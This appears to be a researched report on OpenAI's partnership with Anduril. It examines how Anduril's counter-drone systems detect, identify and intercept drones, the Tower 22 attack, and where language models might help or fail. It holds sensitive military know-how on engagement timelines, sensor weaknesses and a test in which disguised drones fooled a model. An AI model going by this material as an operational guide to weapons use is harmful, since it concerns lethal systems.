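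In the statement, OpenAI described how it was already helping the US Agency for International Development reduce its paperwork and working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on biological research. It suggested it might later help with logistics, translation, summarising documents and reducing civilian harm. It did not mention air defence or any other work with weapons. Less than six weeks later, it announced the partnership with Anduril.

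### How Google, Meta and Anthropic compare

Google gave up its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018 that their technology would help to kill people. The programme continued with Palantir. By 2024 Google was supporting the same DARPA contest as OpenAI, and Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* described a broader softening in Silicon Valley's attitude to the armed forces.

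OpenAI's management met less resistance from employees than Google's had. According to Futurism, which cites Wired's sources inside the company, the change of policy in January 2024 put off some employees but never led to open protest. Some staff questioned the Anduril deal on internal forums in December. The difference may be partly because Google's employees had objected to a contract already under way, whereas OpenAI began with cybersecurity and the care of veterans, which were harder to oppose. The money on offer and the growing number of competitors willing to take it may also have played a part. Lazzaro reported that the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI in October 2024, each worth between $4 million and $60 million.

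Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*, described how the leading AI developers were starting or deepening relationships with the Defense Department. Scale AI used Llama, Meta's family of models, to build Defense Llama, which was trained on military doctrine, the laws of war and US policy to answer questions about defence. Chinese developers had also adapted a Llama model for military use, creating ChatBIT, which gathers intelligence from public sources and helps with military communication. Because Llama is an open-weight model, Meta can do little to stop users who ignore its rules.

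Anthropic kept more control because its model files were not public, but it too relied on intermediaries, Palantir and Amazon. Its earlier policy prohibited customers from designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. In April 2024 Klyman counted only seven of 30 developers with an explicit rule on weapons, among them Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. By November the armed forces could use all three companies' models, but not, at least officially, to make weapons.

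The Anduril partnership brought OpenAI closer to combat than Anthropic's arrangement with Palantir, which was announced as a way for agencies to use Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse information. OpenAI had agreed to help improve a system whose final step is to jam, ram or blow up a target.

### Did the Anduril deal fit the rules?

OpenAI maintained that the partnership complied with its usage policy, so it was relying on an interpretation of the rules, not an exemption from them. The policy's ban on using the models to "develop or use weapons" contained no exception for defensive weapons or uncrewed targets.

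Read literally, OpenAI's rules appear to forbid part of the work. A Roadrunner with an explosive warhead is a weapon by any ordinary definition, and so is an Anvil that rams its target. Software that guides one, or determines when to launch it, helps someone use a weapon. The ban on destroying property is also a problem, since drones are property and most interceptors work by destroying them. Klyman noted that a weapons maker would violate a rule like OpenAI's if it used a model to produce weapons, but said a developer might negotiate a special contract with such a customer.

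OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois defended the deal by appealing to the purpose of the rule. The policy gave weapons and property damage as examples of a broader principle, that users should not harm themselves or others. Stopping an attack drone normally prevents harm, and nobody is aboard to be hurt. This reasoning is sensible when a drone crashes over an empty desert, but weaker over a town, where debris can injure people, or when the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone. It also loosens the rule considerably, because armies describe many of their weapons as defensive, including missiles that kill pilots.

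The answer also depends on what the model does. A radar is not a weapon, and a model that summarises radar tracks for an operator is probably not one either, even if the operator later fires. Recommending which drone to shoot comes closer to using a weapon, and launching the interceptor automatically is very hard to reconcile with the rule. Suchman would reject this distinction because the operator needs the summary to fire. But if every tool that informs a decision to fire counts as a weapon, then maps and weather forecasts do too, and a ban that broad would be close to the one OpenAI had abandoned in January.

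OpenAI has since dealt with such cases more openly. The policy in force since 20 November 2026 still bans developing, procuring and using weapons, but it lets OpenAI approve exceptions for particular partners, including for national security work. In December 2024 the company offered only its own assurance that the deal complied with its policy, and outsiders could not check this.

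## How does Anduril's counter-drone system find and stop a drone?

Anduril's counter-drone software detects an approaching drone, tracks it and helps identify it. In the demonstrations that Anduril and its customers have described, a person then marked the drone as hostile and ordered the interception. Most public descriptions come from the company or the armed forces, so they are a better guide to how the system is meant to work than to how reliable it is.

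The equipment varies by customer. ASDNews' *Anduril Demos and Delivers Counter-UAS Capabilities* (2025) describes a portable kit for US Northern Command, which defends the US homeland. The kit contains a mobile version of the Sentry tower, an infrared sensor called Wisp, a Pulsar unit that detects and jams radio links, and the Anvil ramming drone. It also has its own power supply, computers and network. It does not include the larger Roadrunner interceptor, but a package that the United States approved for Kuwait in June 2026 includes both Anvil and Roadrunner, according to Binnie's *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait*.

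### Detecting the drone

If an attack drone flies towards a base with this equipment, radar will probably detect it first, unless the drone is close to the ground. Holland Michel's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019), a survey from Bard College, covers the weaknesses of each kind of sensor, and Aviation Week's *Study* summarises them. Radio receivers work less well where other transmitters interfere, as in a city, and they may not recognise a new or altered drone because they depend on a library of known signals. Fog hampers cameras, and strong sunlight can too.

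Wisp helps at night because it detects heat, and it does not send out a signal that an enemy could locate. But bad weather limits infrared sensors too.

Adding sensors also creates work. Dominicus, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, warns that systems combining radar with optical sensors can produce large numbers of false alerts. The crew has to check each alert or decide to ignore it, and after dismissing dozens of birds in a night, they may dismiss a real drone too.

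Anduril was using specialised machine learning for this sorting long before it worked with OpenAI. Anduril's *Principles*, a guide for software developers, explains that its first Sentry towers had onboard computers that ran computer vision (software that recognises objects in images). These computers also combined the sensor data and picked out suspected threats without a human operator. In a system for US Special Operations Command, machine learning analysed radar and camera data, according to Nettlefold. A model built for one narrow job like this can be small enough to run in the field and does not need to understand language.

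### Turning detections into a track

The base now has a radar contact and perhaps a warm spot on an infrared image. Lattice has to determine whether both come from the same object. Fusion software generally does this by predicting where each tracked object will be next. If a drone is flying at 50 metres a second and the radar reports once a second, the next report should be about 50 metres further along its course. The software adds a report to an existing track if it is close enough to the predicted position, and otherwise starts a new track. Two drones flying closer together than the sensors' margin of error can therefore be recorded as a single track.

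Anduril's *Entities overview* describes how Lattice stores the result. A "track" is any contact that friendly forces do not directly control, such as an enemy drone or an airliner broadcasting its position. Towers and other machines that an operator controls are "assets". Lattice shows both on a shared map, which it copies between the computers on its network.

Most of the information in a track is optional. A radar contact can appear on the map before anyone knows what it is, and a camera can add details later. This warns the operator early, but they may have to act on an incomplete record.

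The map has other limits that matter in a fast attack. Copies on different computers agree only "eventually", so two operators may briefly see different pictures. Lattice also deletes a track if no sensor updates it before its expiry time, and creates an entry again if the object reappears. A drone that passes behind a hill could therefore look like a new arrival when it comes back into view.

### Identifying the drone

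The operator needs to know whether the object is a bird, a friendly aircraft, a hobbyist's drone or an attacker. Machine learning can help distinguish a bird from a drone, because they look different on camera and move differently. It is much less useful for judging the intentions of whoever launched the drone. A shop-bought drone over a base may belong to a hobbyist who flew it there by mistake or to someone surveying the base for an attack, and the two drones can look identical.

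Friendly aircraft are easier to recognise if they broadcast their identity, but many small drones do not. The operator then has to rely on flight schedules, calls to other units and local rules about who may fly where. This information may not be in Lattice, and collecting it can take longer than any other step.

An Anduril company profile from IDGA, a defence events organiser, says that the system automates detection, tracking and identification, leaving human operators to counter the threat. But Anduril's developer guide gives the example of an operator manually marking a track as hostile under the unit's standard procedures. The two descriptions are compatible if "identification" means recognising the type of object, while a person judges whether it is an enemy. Once someone marks a track as hostile, the label can spread to other computers on the network, even if it is wrong.

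### Who has to approve the shot?

Schimpf (2023), in *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, told Congress that users decide how to respond to what Lattice shows them. A Roadrunner demonstration in Nevada in November 2023 shows what this involved in practice. Bloomberg watched it, and The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover* relays its account:

1. A Sentry tower detected and tracked the target drone, and sent its speed and course to Lattice.
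2. The operator looked at images of the drone and marked it as hostile.
3. The operator launched a Roadrunner, which flew towards the target and sent back images and data from its own sensors.
4. The operator ordered the Roadrunner to engage.
5. Lattice showed that the interception had succeeded.

The operator therefore made three separate decisions, and the software handled most of the tasks between them. Anvil similarly follows a target by itself but intercepts it only "with human operator command", according to Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026).

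US policy does not require this approval. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the directive requires a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. An earlier version of the directive explicitly allowed weapons under human supervision to select and engage targets other than people when defending a staffed base against a very fast or overwhelming attack. A swarm of drones approaching a base closely fits that description.

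The rules may also change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Lattice appears to accept orders from either a person or software. It records which "integration, or operator" initiated each task it sends to a machine, according to Anduril's documentation. An integration is another piece of software. Either a person or a system can also change a track's details, according to the company's guide to tracks. This suggests that human approval depends on how Anduril and the customer set up each system, and that they could change this without building a new one. It does not show that any customer allows software to launch an interceptor, and a weapon may have its own safeguards.

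### Choosing an effector

If the drone depends on a radio link, the system's operator can try to jam the link with Pulsar. This uses no ammunition, and the operator can try again if jamming fails. Anduril's chief strategy officer, Chris Brose, said the company developed Roadrunner partly because jamming cannot stop a growing number of drones.

The Marine Corps uses Anvil against smaller drones, those in the US military's Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms). Anvil launches from a box, and tracking data from the base's other sensors guides it to its target. Because it can bring down a drone by hitting it, it poses less risk to people on the ground than a missile would, although both aircraft may still fall on someone. In a March 2026 test in Arizona, Anvil destroyed "various" drones in these groups, but the Marine Corps did not say how many it missed.

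A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, so stopping one requires a larger interceptor, such as Roadrunner. Two small jet engines take Roadrunner to just below the speed of sound. It takes off vertically from a box that Anduril calls a nest, then uses its own sensors and computer to find the target and calculate a course to meet it. It lands upright on four legs, and Palmer Luckey said it could refuel and take off again within minutes.

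When Anduril unveiled Roadrunner in 2023, Luckey put its price in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The War Zone compared this with about $400,000 for the latest Stinger, a small anti-aircraft missile, so Roadrunner is not clearly cheap for a single shot. It saves money mainly when it investigates a suspicious object and returns without attacking, because a Stinger cannot be recovered once fired. A Roadrunner that destroys its target with its warhead is also lost.

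Brose described this as the ability to "launch without regret". An operator can send up a Roadrunner as soon as a sensor detects a possible threat, then use the interceptor's images to identify the object. Defense Daily reports that the operator can recall some of the interceptors if there are fewer threats than expected, and that one person can supervise several. This gives the operator more time to identify the object, but it also puts an armed aircraft in the air before anyone knows whether the object is hostile, perhaps near friendly or civilian traffic.

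### Checking that the drone is down

The operator also has to know whether the interception worked. In the Nevada demonstration, the Roadrunner did not destroy the target, because Anduril wanted to show the interceptor landing afterwards. An onboard sensor registered that it had come close enough to the target, and Lattice reported a success. The test showed that the Roadrunner could reach a drone, but it did not test the warhead or whether Lattice could recognise wreckage.

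In a real attack, a track may disappear because the drone has crashed or because the sensors have lost it. A jammed drone might land, hover or continue on its course. A camera can often show what happened, but the operator may already need it for the next drone.

### How much time does the operator have?

A Shahed flies at roughly 50 metres a second, or about 112 miles an hour. If the base detects one 4 kilometres away, it has about 80 seconds to complete these steps. If it detects the drone only at 1 kilometre, perhaps because the drone came over a ridge, it has about 20 seconds.

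The operator has less time than this to decide, because the interceptor needs time to reach the drone. Suppose the interceptor flies at 75 metres a second and must hit the drone at least 300 metres from the base. It covers that distance in 4 seconds, during which the drone flies 200 metres, so the operator must launch before the drone comes within 500 metres, 10 seconds from the base. That leaves 70 seconds for everything before launch in the 4-kilometre case, and 10 seconds in the 1-kilometre case.

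Now suppose that ten drones arrive together and one operator deals with them in turn:

| Attack | Time until the drones arrive | Time before the last safe launch | Average time per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, detected at 4 km | 80 seconds | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
| One drone, detected at 1 km | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Ten drones, detected at 4 km | 80 seconds | 70 seconds | 7 seconds |
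| Ten drones, detected at 1 km | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the interceptor reaches full speed immediately, that there are enough interceptors, and that none of them misses. If it takes 5 seconds to check the result of the first shot, the operator must launch the first interceptor while the drone is still 1,250 metres away to leave time for a second. This cuts the decision time in the 4-kilometre case from 70 seconds to 55. If the base detects the drone at 1 kilometre, there is no time for a second shot.

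Seven seconds may be enough to click on a target that the software has identified correctly, but not to compare a blurred image with a flight schedule or telephone another unit. The operator will probably accept whatever label the software suggests, so their approval provides little protection against its mistakes.

Detecting drones earlier helps more than speeding up any later step. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the first detection determines how much time there is to respond, and that machine learning could help with detection. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), by Pettyjohn and Campbell, found that most US drone defences could stop only one target at a time, according to The Defense Post. The two researchers still saw gaps in detection and response time in February 2026, as Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Insights*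 (2026) reports.

Lattice is meant to reduce the operator's workload by handling many tracks at once and suggesting responses. The US Army has since chosen it to control counter-drone weapons, and Anduril says one operator will be able to handle several threats, according to the UK Defence Journal. To be worth adding, a language model would have to save the operator time or help them use it better.

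### What went wrong at Tower 22

The January 2024 attack on Tower 22 shows that identification can fail even when there is more time. Two US officials cited in an early report, *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan* (Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston, 2024), thought the drone probably got past the defences because the base confused it with an American one. *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan* (West Hawaii Today, 2024) reported the same explanation from a preliminary military report.

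The Army's full investigation found otherwise, according to the Washington Post's account, published by Stars and Stripes (2025). The investigation report runs to more than 4,500 pages, but the Army withheld over half of them. Just after 4 a.m., the base received a warning that militia groups were discussing an attack online. At 5.30, the night crew was watching a US drone return from a surveillance flight. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew was still following the US drone with their powerful camera. The attacking drone hit the living quarters at 5.35.

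Early reports said the crew had mistaken the object for an American drone. Investigators instead found that the crew had never properly tried to identify it, and blamed this "failure to interrogate or assess" the object. The soldiers on watch said they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The returning US drone may still have contributed by distracting them, and the militants may have timed their attack to coincide with its landing.

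The crew had about four minutes, three times as long as in the 80-second example. That was enough time to order everyone to take cover, even without an effector that could stop the drone. The investigation found that the soldiers were exhausted and unsure of their roles. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew felt unable to make important decisions. The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders and increased training.

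The base's equipment was also inadequate. Its radars could not classify an object as a drone, and its only counter-drone weapons were electronic. Four months before the attack, the regional command had refused a request for a system that could shoot drones down, because it had only one available and other troops needed it for training. It also refused a request for a better radar. The attack wounded more than 70 people, many more than first counted.

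The Post does not name the companies that made the base's equipment, so the attack is not evidence for or against Anduril's products. Software like Lattice might have helped by flagging the unknown object and turning a second camera towards it. But it could not have supplied the missing interceptor or given a tired crew the confidence to wake the base, and the crew might have dismissed another alert as they did the two "birds".

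### Failures of Anduril's products

Anduril's equipment has failed in tests. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* reported several incidents. One involved a counter-drone product, an interceptor drone that crashed in Oregon in August 2025 and started a 22-acre fire, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

Luckey dismissed the fire as trivial. He said that it had burned 0.0002% of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base, has more than 200 fires a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). For 22 acres to be 0.0002% of the site, the site would have to cover about 17,000 square miles, more than a sixth of Oregon. Luckey may have been counting the range's airspace, or the digest may have got the number wrong. Either way, the size of the fire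 is little help in working out why the interceptor crashed or whether one could crash over an occupied base.

Another failure involved Lattice, though not in a counter-drone system. During a Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running the software stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions. People worked through the night to tow them ashore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's account of a follow-up report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

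The boats' software had different tasks from a system that tracks drones, so the same fault would not necessarily occur in both. Stopping may also be the right response when a boat loses its way, but an air-defence system that stops during an attack leaves the base exposed.

Other reports from the same week described problems with Anduril's attack and reconnaissance drones. Its Altius drones crashed twice in Air Force tests, and Ukrainian soldiers complained that Russian jamming disrupted its Ghost drone. Neither product defends against drones, so these problems are weak evidence about how well Roadrunner or Anvil works.

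Anduril replied that it does "fail … a lot" because it tests constantly. It said the reported incidents were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year and accused the press of repeating isolated cases and factual errors, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Schimpf told Semafor that people get "grumpy" when a company disrupts an industry and look for ways to knock the company down.

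Anduril has a point about testing, since engineers crash prototypes to find faults before soldiers depend on them, and a developer that never reports a failure is probably not testing hard enough. But the total number of tests does not show how often Anvil or Roadrunner stops a drone. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many interceptions Anduril attempted, how many succeeded, and how closely the targets resembled enemy drones.

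## What could OpenAI's models add, and where could they fail?

A language model could help most with the written and spoken information around an attack, and least with detecting and tracking drones, which small specialised programs already do in a fraction of a second. Two months before the partnership, the US Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, divided drone defence into detecting the object, working out what to do, and having the means to act. Albon (2024), in *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech*, reported that Bush saw the most room for improvement in the second of these.

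OpenAI and Anduril's stated aims would involve at least four jobs for a model: summarising reports, answering questions, turning orders into instructions for machines, and classifying tracks. The companies announced no test results for these jobs, so the best evidence comes from researchers who have tried similar models on similar work.

### Summarising reports for an operator

For this job the model would receive Lattice's tracks, converted into text, along with radio messages, intelligence warnings and flight schedules. It would produce a few sentences for the operator to read or hear.

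Ordinary software can do much of this. It can instantly list tracks by how soon each object will arrive, most urgent first, with no risk of misleading wording. A language model becomes useful when the important information is in free text. At Tower 22, a warning that militias were discussing an attack online reached the base almost an hour and a half before the unknown object appeared on radar. A model with access to both could have displayed the earlier warning beside the new contact.

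A summary may leave out the one report that matters or include something that no sensor detected. Linking each sentence to its source lets an operator check what the summary contains, but not what is missing. Summarising is therefore safer when people have time to read the original reports, for example during a crew handover or when writing up an attack. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the armed forces could adopt many known applications through commercial cloud services with very little development work. Cloud services suit a headquarters better than a vehicle that may lose its connection.

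### Answering questions in plain language

An operator might ask which unidentified objects are within two kilometres, or whether local rules allow jamming near a civilian airport. The first question needs only a simple database search, and a button on the map would answer it faster than a language model. The second requires consulting documents, so a model would be more useful there, especially to the lightly trained vehicle crews Schimpf had in mind.

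The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tried this with a system that needs no internet connection, on a computer with a laptop graphics card. They gave three open-weight models and four Brazilian Air Force image analysts ten multiple-choice questions based on an air force manual for identifying electronic equipment. The analysts could consult the manual.

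Three analysts answered all ten questions correctly and the fourth got eight right, taking between 15 and 42 minutes. The best models got eight right, and one of them, Qwen 2.5, finished in about seven minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When Dantas and colleagues also required a justification of two to four lines, it took about two minutes per question. The smallest model, Llama 3.1, slowed from 3 seconds to 44, and its score fell from seven to five.

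The scores are based on only ten questions, so they are too rough to rank the models. The times are more informative, because an operator who wants to check an answer needs the slower version that gives reasons. OpenAI's leading models would probably answer more accurately, but they need far more computing power than a laptop has.

### Turning orders into machine instructions

Suppose an operator tells the system to send an interceptor to look at an object north of the fence, but not to attack it. The model has to turn this into a command that other software can run, specifying the track, the interceptor and the type of task. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a similar design for flying drones, in which a language model interprets the request and separate programs then plan the route, work out the exact path and control the aircraft. Human pilots can inspect and change the inputs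 to each program.

Speaking an order is convenient for a soldier whose hands are full, and OpenAI's technology later featured in a Pentagon contest for voice control of drones. Software can reject a command that has the wrong format or names an interceptor the unit doesn't have. It will probably accept a well-formed command for the wrong track, so the operator needs to see the chosen object on the map before anything launches. For a short list of standard orders, buttons or a small speech recogniser with a fixed vocabulary would reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

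Deciding which interceptor should go after which drone is harder. Ten interceptors can be paired with ten drones in about 3.6 million ways. In a simulation described in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a language model chose pairings close to the best geometric arrangement. It took one or two seconds to return each answer as a list of numbers with a one-sentence reason.

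Standard algorithms can find the best pairing for a problem of this size almost instantly, but someone must first define "best", for instance as the shortest total flight time. The language model didn't need that definition, which saves effort but also means that nobody can check in advance how it will weigh a small drone nearby against a large one further away.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested how much of this decision to leave to a model. In its simulation, four defenders protected an area against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. In one team, a single model gave every defender its task. In the other, an ordinary auction algorithm assigned tasks based on the defenders' bids, and each defender had its own model that could make limited adjustments to that defender's bids. Both teams used a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Intruders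 got through in 32% of runs with the single model and 15% of runs with the auction.

When the researchers let the cheap model set the weights in the bidding formula, the auction team did much worse, and intruders got through in 53% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did far better with the same freedom. Against four intruders on a reliable network, its team failed in 7 of 30 runs, compared with 23 of 30 for the cheap model. However, this was no better than the cheap model had done with limited options. The auction algorithm also kept defenders from duplicating work. On a reliable network, two or more defenders were committed to the same task in 68% of checks without the algorithm and in none with it.

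The simulation was deliberately simple, with movement in two dimensions and sensors that never missed an object in view. Ullah and colleagues do not claim that it represents a real counter-drone system. Still, the results suggest that a model can help by choosing among a few safe options while conventional software handles coordination.

### Classifying tracks

To classify an object, the model would receive its speed, height and course, perhaps with a camera image, and return a label such as "bird" or "attack drone". Anduril's data would matter most for this task, but OpenAI's models would also face their strongest competition here, from small programs built only to recognise objects.

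Those programs are fast but can fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, lists one detector that scored 0.970 out of 1 on one collection of images, 0.678 on another and 0.498 on a third designed to test whether software can tell drones from birds. A program that works well at one base may therefore do badly at another with different weather, wildlife or cameras.

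A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, may handle unfamiliar objects better. *DroneGround* (Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2026) combined a small detector with a vision-language model, PaliGemma, to identify what a drone was carrying. The detector located the drone and cropped the image to it. PaliGemma then described the load in a short phrase, such as "a drone carrying a box payload".

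On 3,500 synthetic and real images, the combination had an F1 score of 96.3%, against 82.5% for a detector trained on a fixed list of loads. F1 combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The fixed-list detector was usually right when it reported a load, but it missed 28% of the loads. When the researchers withheld all images of guns from training and then tested both systems on guns, the combined system scored 80.4% and the detector 42.7%, although the combined system often labelled the load only as "an object". That label is still useful to an operator because a drone carrying an unknown object deserves a closer look.

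PaliGemma is far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI might help Anduril more by building a similarly small model than by supplying its largest ones. The combination also doesn't solve the problem of distance, because it failed mainly when the load was very small, blurred or hidden by the drone's body, and at long range a load may fill only a few pixels.

Disguise can also fool the models. In a further experiment, Ullah and colleagues added birds and civilian drones to their simulation and gave the models a picture of every object. GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders to harmless objects in ten runs. But when the researchers replaced the pictures of attack drones with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds, GPT-6.1 Sol ignored the intruders in about 60% of its decisions, up from 1% in one type of team and 16% in the other.

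The disguise was not subtle, since two of the four pictures showed someone holding the bird drone. The models also received each object's speed, and many intruders flew faster than any bird can, so a one-line rule in ordinary software could have caught those. Adding a sentence to the model's instructions, warning that intruders might look like birds, cut GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate to zero in one team and 25% in the other, but people can only write such warnings for tricks they already know about.

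### What fine-tuning can teach

If the planned training on Anduril's records starts from an existing model, it is called fine-tuning, or further training on a specialised dataset. Developers give the model an example, such as a radar track, and compare its answer with the correct label. They then slightly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct answer more likely, and repeat this over thousands of examples.

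Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computation. Pandat and colleagues reduced this by using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the new table is W′ = W + BA, where BA is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4% as many.

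Researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 5,500 images with descriptions, of which only about 250 were real. This raised its F1 score on cropped images from 91.6% to 96.3%. The gain is useful, but most of PaliGemma's performance came from its general training. Fine-tuning might help more with radar tracks, which general training hardly covers.

Anduril's library probably contains far more tracks of birds, friendly aircraft and test drones than of real attacks. If a library of 10,000 tracks includes ten attacks, a model that labels everything harmless is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack. Developers can give the attacks more weight in training, but repeating the same ten examples mostly teaches the model to recognise those ten. Simulated attacks add variety, but they leave out kinds of attack that their designers didn't think of.

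New drones are harder still, because an enemy who changes a drone's shape, speed or route produces tracks unlike any in the library, and the correct labels may not be available until after the first attacks. Existing labels can also be wrong. If Anduril trained a model on judgments like the Tower 22 crew's two "birds" without checking them, the model would learn to make the same mistakes.

The companies could measure how serious these problems are by holding back all records of one drone type, or from one base, during training and then testing the model on them. An average score over the whole library would mostly reflect how well the model recognises familiar objects.

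### What a few seconds cost

Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second and a model needs five seconds to answer. The drone travels 250 metres before the answer arrives. If the base detected the drone at one kilometre and the crew has about ten seconds before the last safe launch, waiting for the model uses half that time.

The same calculation shows how much the published systems differ:

| Task | Source | Time per answer | Distance flown at 50 m/s |
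|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a drone's load | Pandat and colleagues | 0.022 seconds | 1 metre |
| Pairing interceptors with targets | *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* | 1–2 seconds | 50–100 metres |
| Directing defenders with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ullah and colleagues | 2.0 seconds | 100 metres |
| Directing defenders with GPT-6.1 Sol | Ullah and colleagues | 5.7 seconds | 285 metres |
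| Answering from a manual, with reasons (Llama 3.1) | Dantas and colleagues | 44 seconds | 2.2 kilometres |
| Answering from a manual, with reasons (Qwen 2.5) | Dantas and colleagues | 122 seconds | 6.1 kilometres |

These times come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide. Ullah and colleagues paused their simulation while the models worked, so their results don't show the effect of delay. The defenders needed a new decision every second, but in real time GPT-6.1 Sol's answer would have arrived more than five seconds late.

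A slow answer from the model does less harm if the operator doesn't have to wait for it. Lattice could query the model as soon as a track appears and show the answer when it is ready, while faster software continues to follow the drone. The operator could then launch an interceptor without the model's advice, though a crew that has learned to expect that advice might still hesitate.

### Why most alarms could be false

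Even highly accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a base tracks 1,000 harmless objects and one hostile drone, and its software detects 99% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects. It will raise about ten false alarms and, almost certainly, one real one, so only about one alarm in eleven will be genuine.

To make half of the alarms genuine, the developers would have to reduce false alarms to 0.1% of harmless tracks. A second check with the same accuracy as the first would help more, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. It would then remove nearly all of the ten false alarms, and about nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real.

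A camera might provide an independent check on a radar, but a language model that analyses the same radar track as the first program probably would not, because whatever caused the first program's error could cause the same error in the model. The model could help more by using information that the sensors lack, such as a flight plan showing that a friendly drone is due at that time and place.

### Consistency

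In his conversation with George, Schimpf said that Anduril would begin by automating mechanical tasks and make the results "very predictable", then add more sophisticated functions as trust grew. Language models are a difficult fit for this approach because the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants of a question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

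Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, so an operator who waits longer for an answer may not get a much better one. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses.

Neither test used images from a counter-drone system. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A model fine-tuned on drone images might do much better at a base. Still, the results show why one successful demonstration is weak evidence, since a model might answer differently if the same scene were in slightly different light.

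### Can the operator catch the mistakes?

In response to such worries, Anduril said the model would give information to operators, who would make the decisions. If that is true, several of the problems above become less serious, because an operator can look at the camera image, call another unit or ignore a summary that makes no sense.

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024, thinks this offers little protection. Writing for the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, she called the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons "superficial" in practice. The main difference is often a person who is likely to accept the machine's advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. She also argued that language models fall far short of the accuracy and reliability long required of defence and other safety-critical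 systems.

Khlaaf also doubts that the Pentagon will find the faults in time. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the department's contracts for advanced AI models allow. She added that the Pentagon had recently halved its main testing office.

Experiments support her concern about people. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated flight. All had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, while those without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

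In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Air-defence crews may respond differently because they train for the job and know that lives depend on it. If they respond in the same way, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

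Khlaaf's argument is strongest when the operator has only seconds, such as when ten drones arrive together. It is weaker as an argument against every use of a model, because crews also make mistakes without one, as they did at Tower 22. A useful test would compare the same crews with and without the model, in drills that include cases where the model is wrong.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Over-reliance on automation led to deaths in air defence long before language models existed. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

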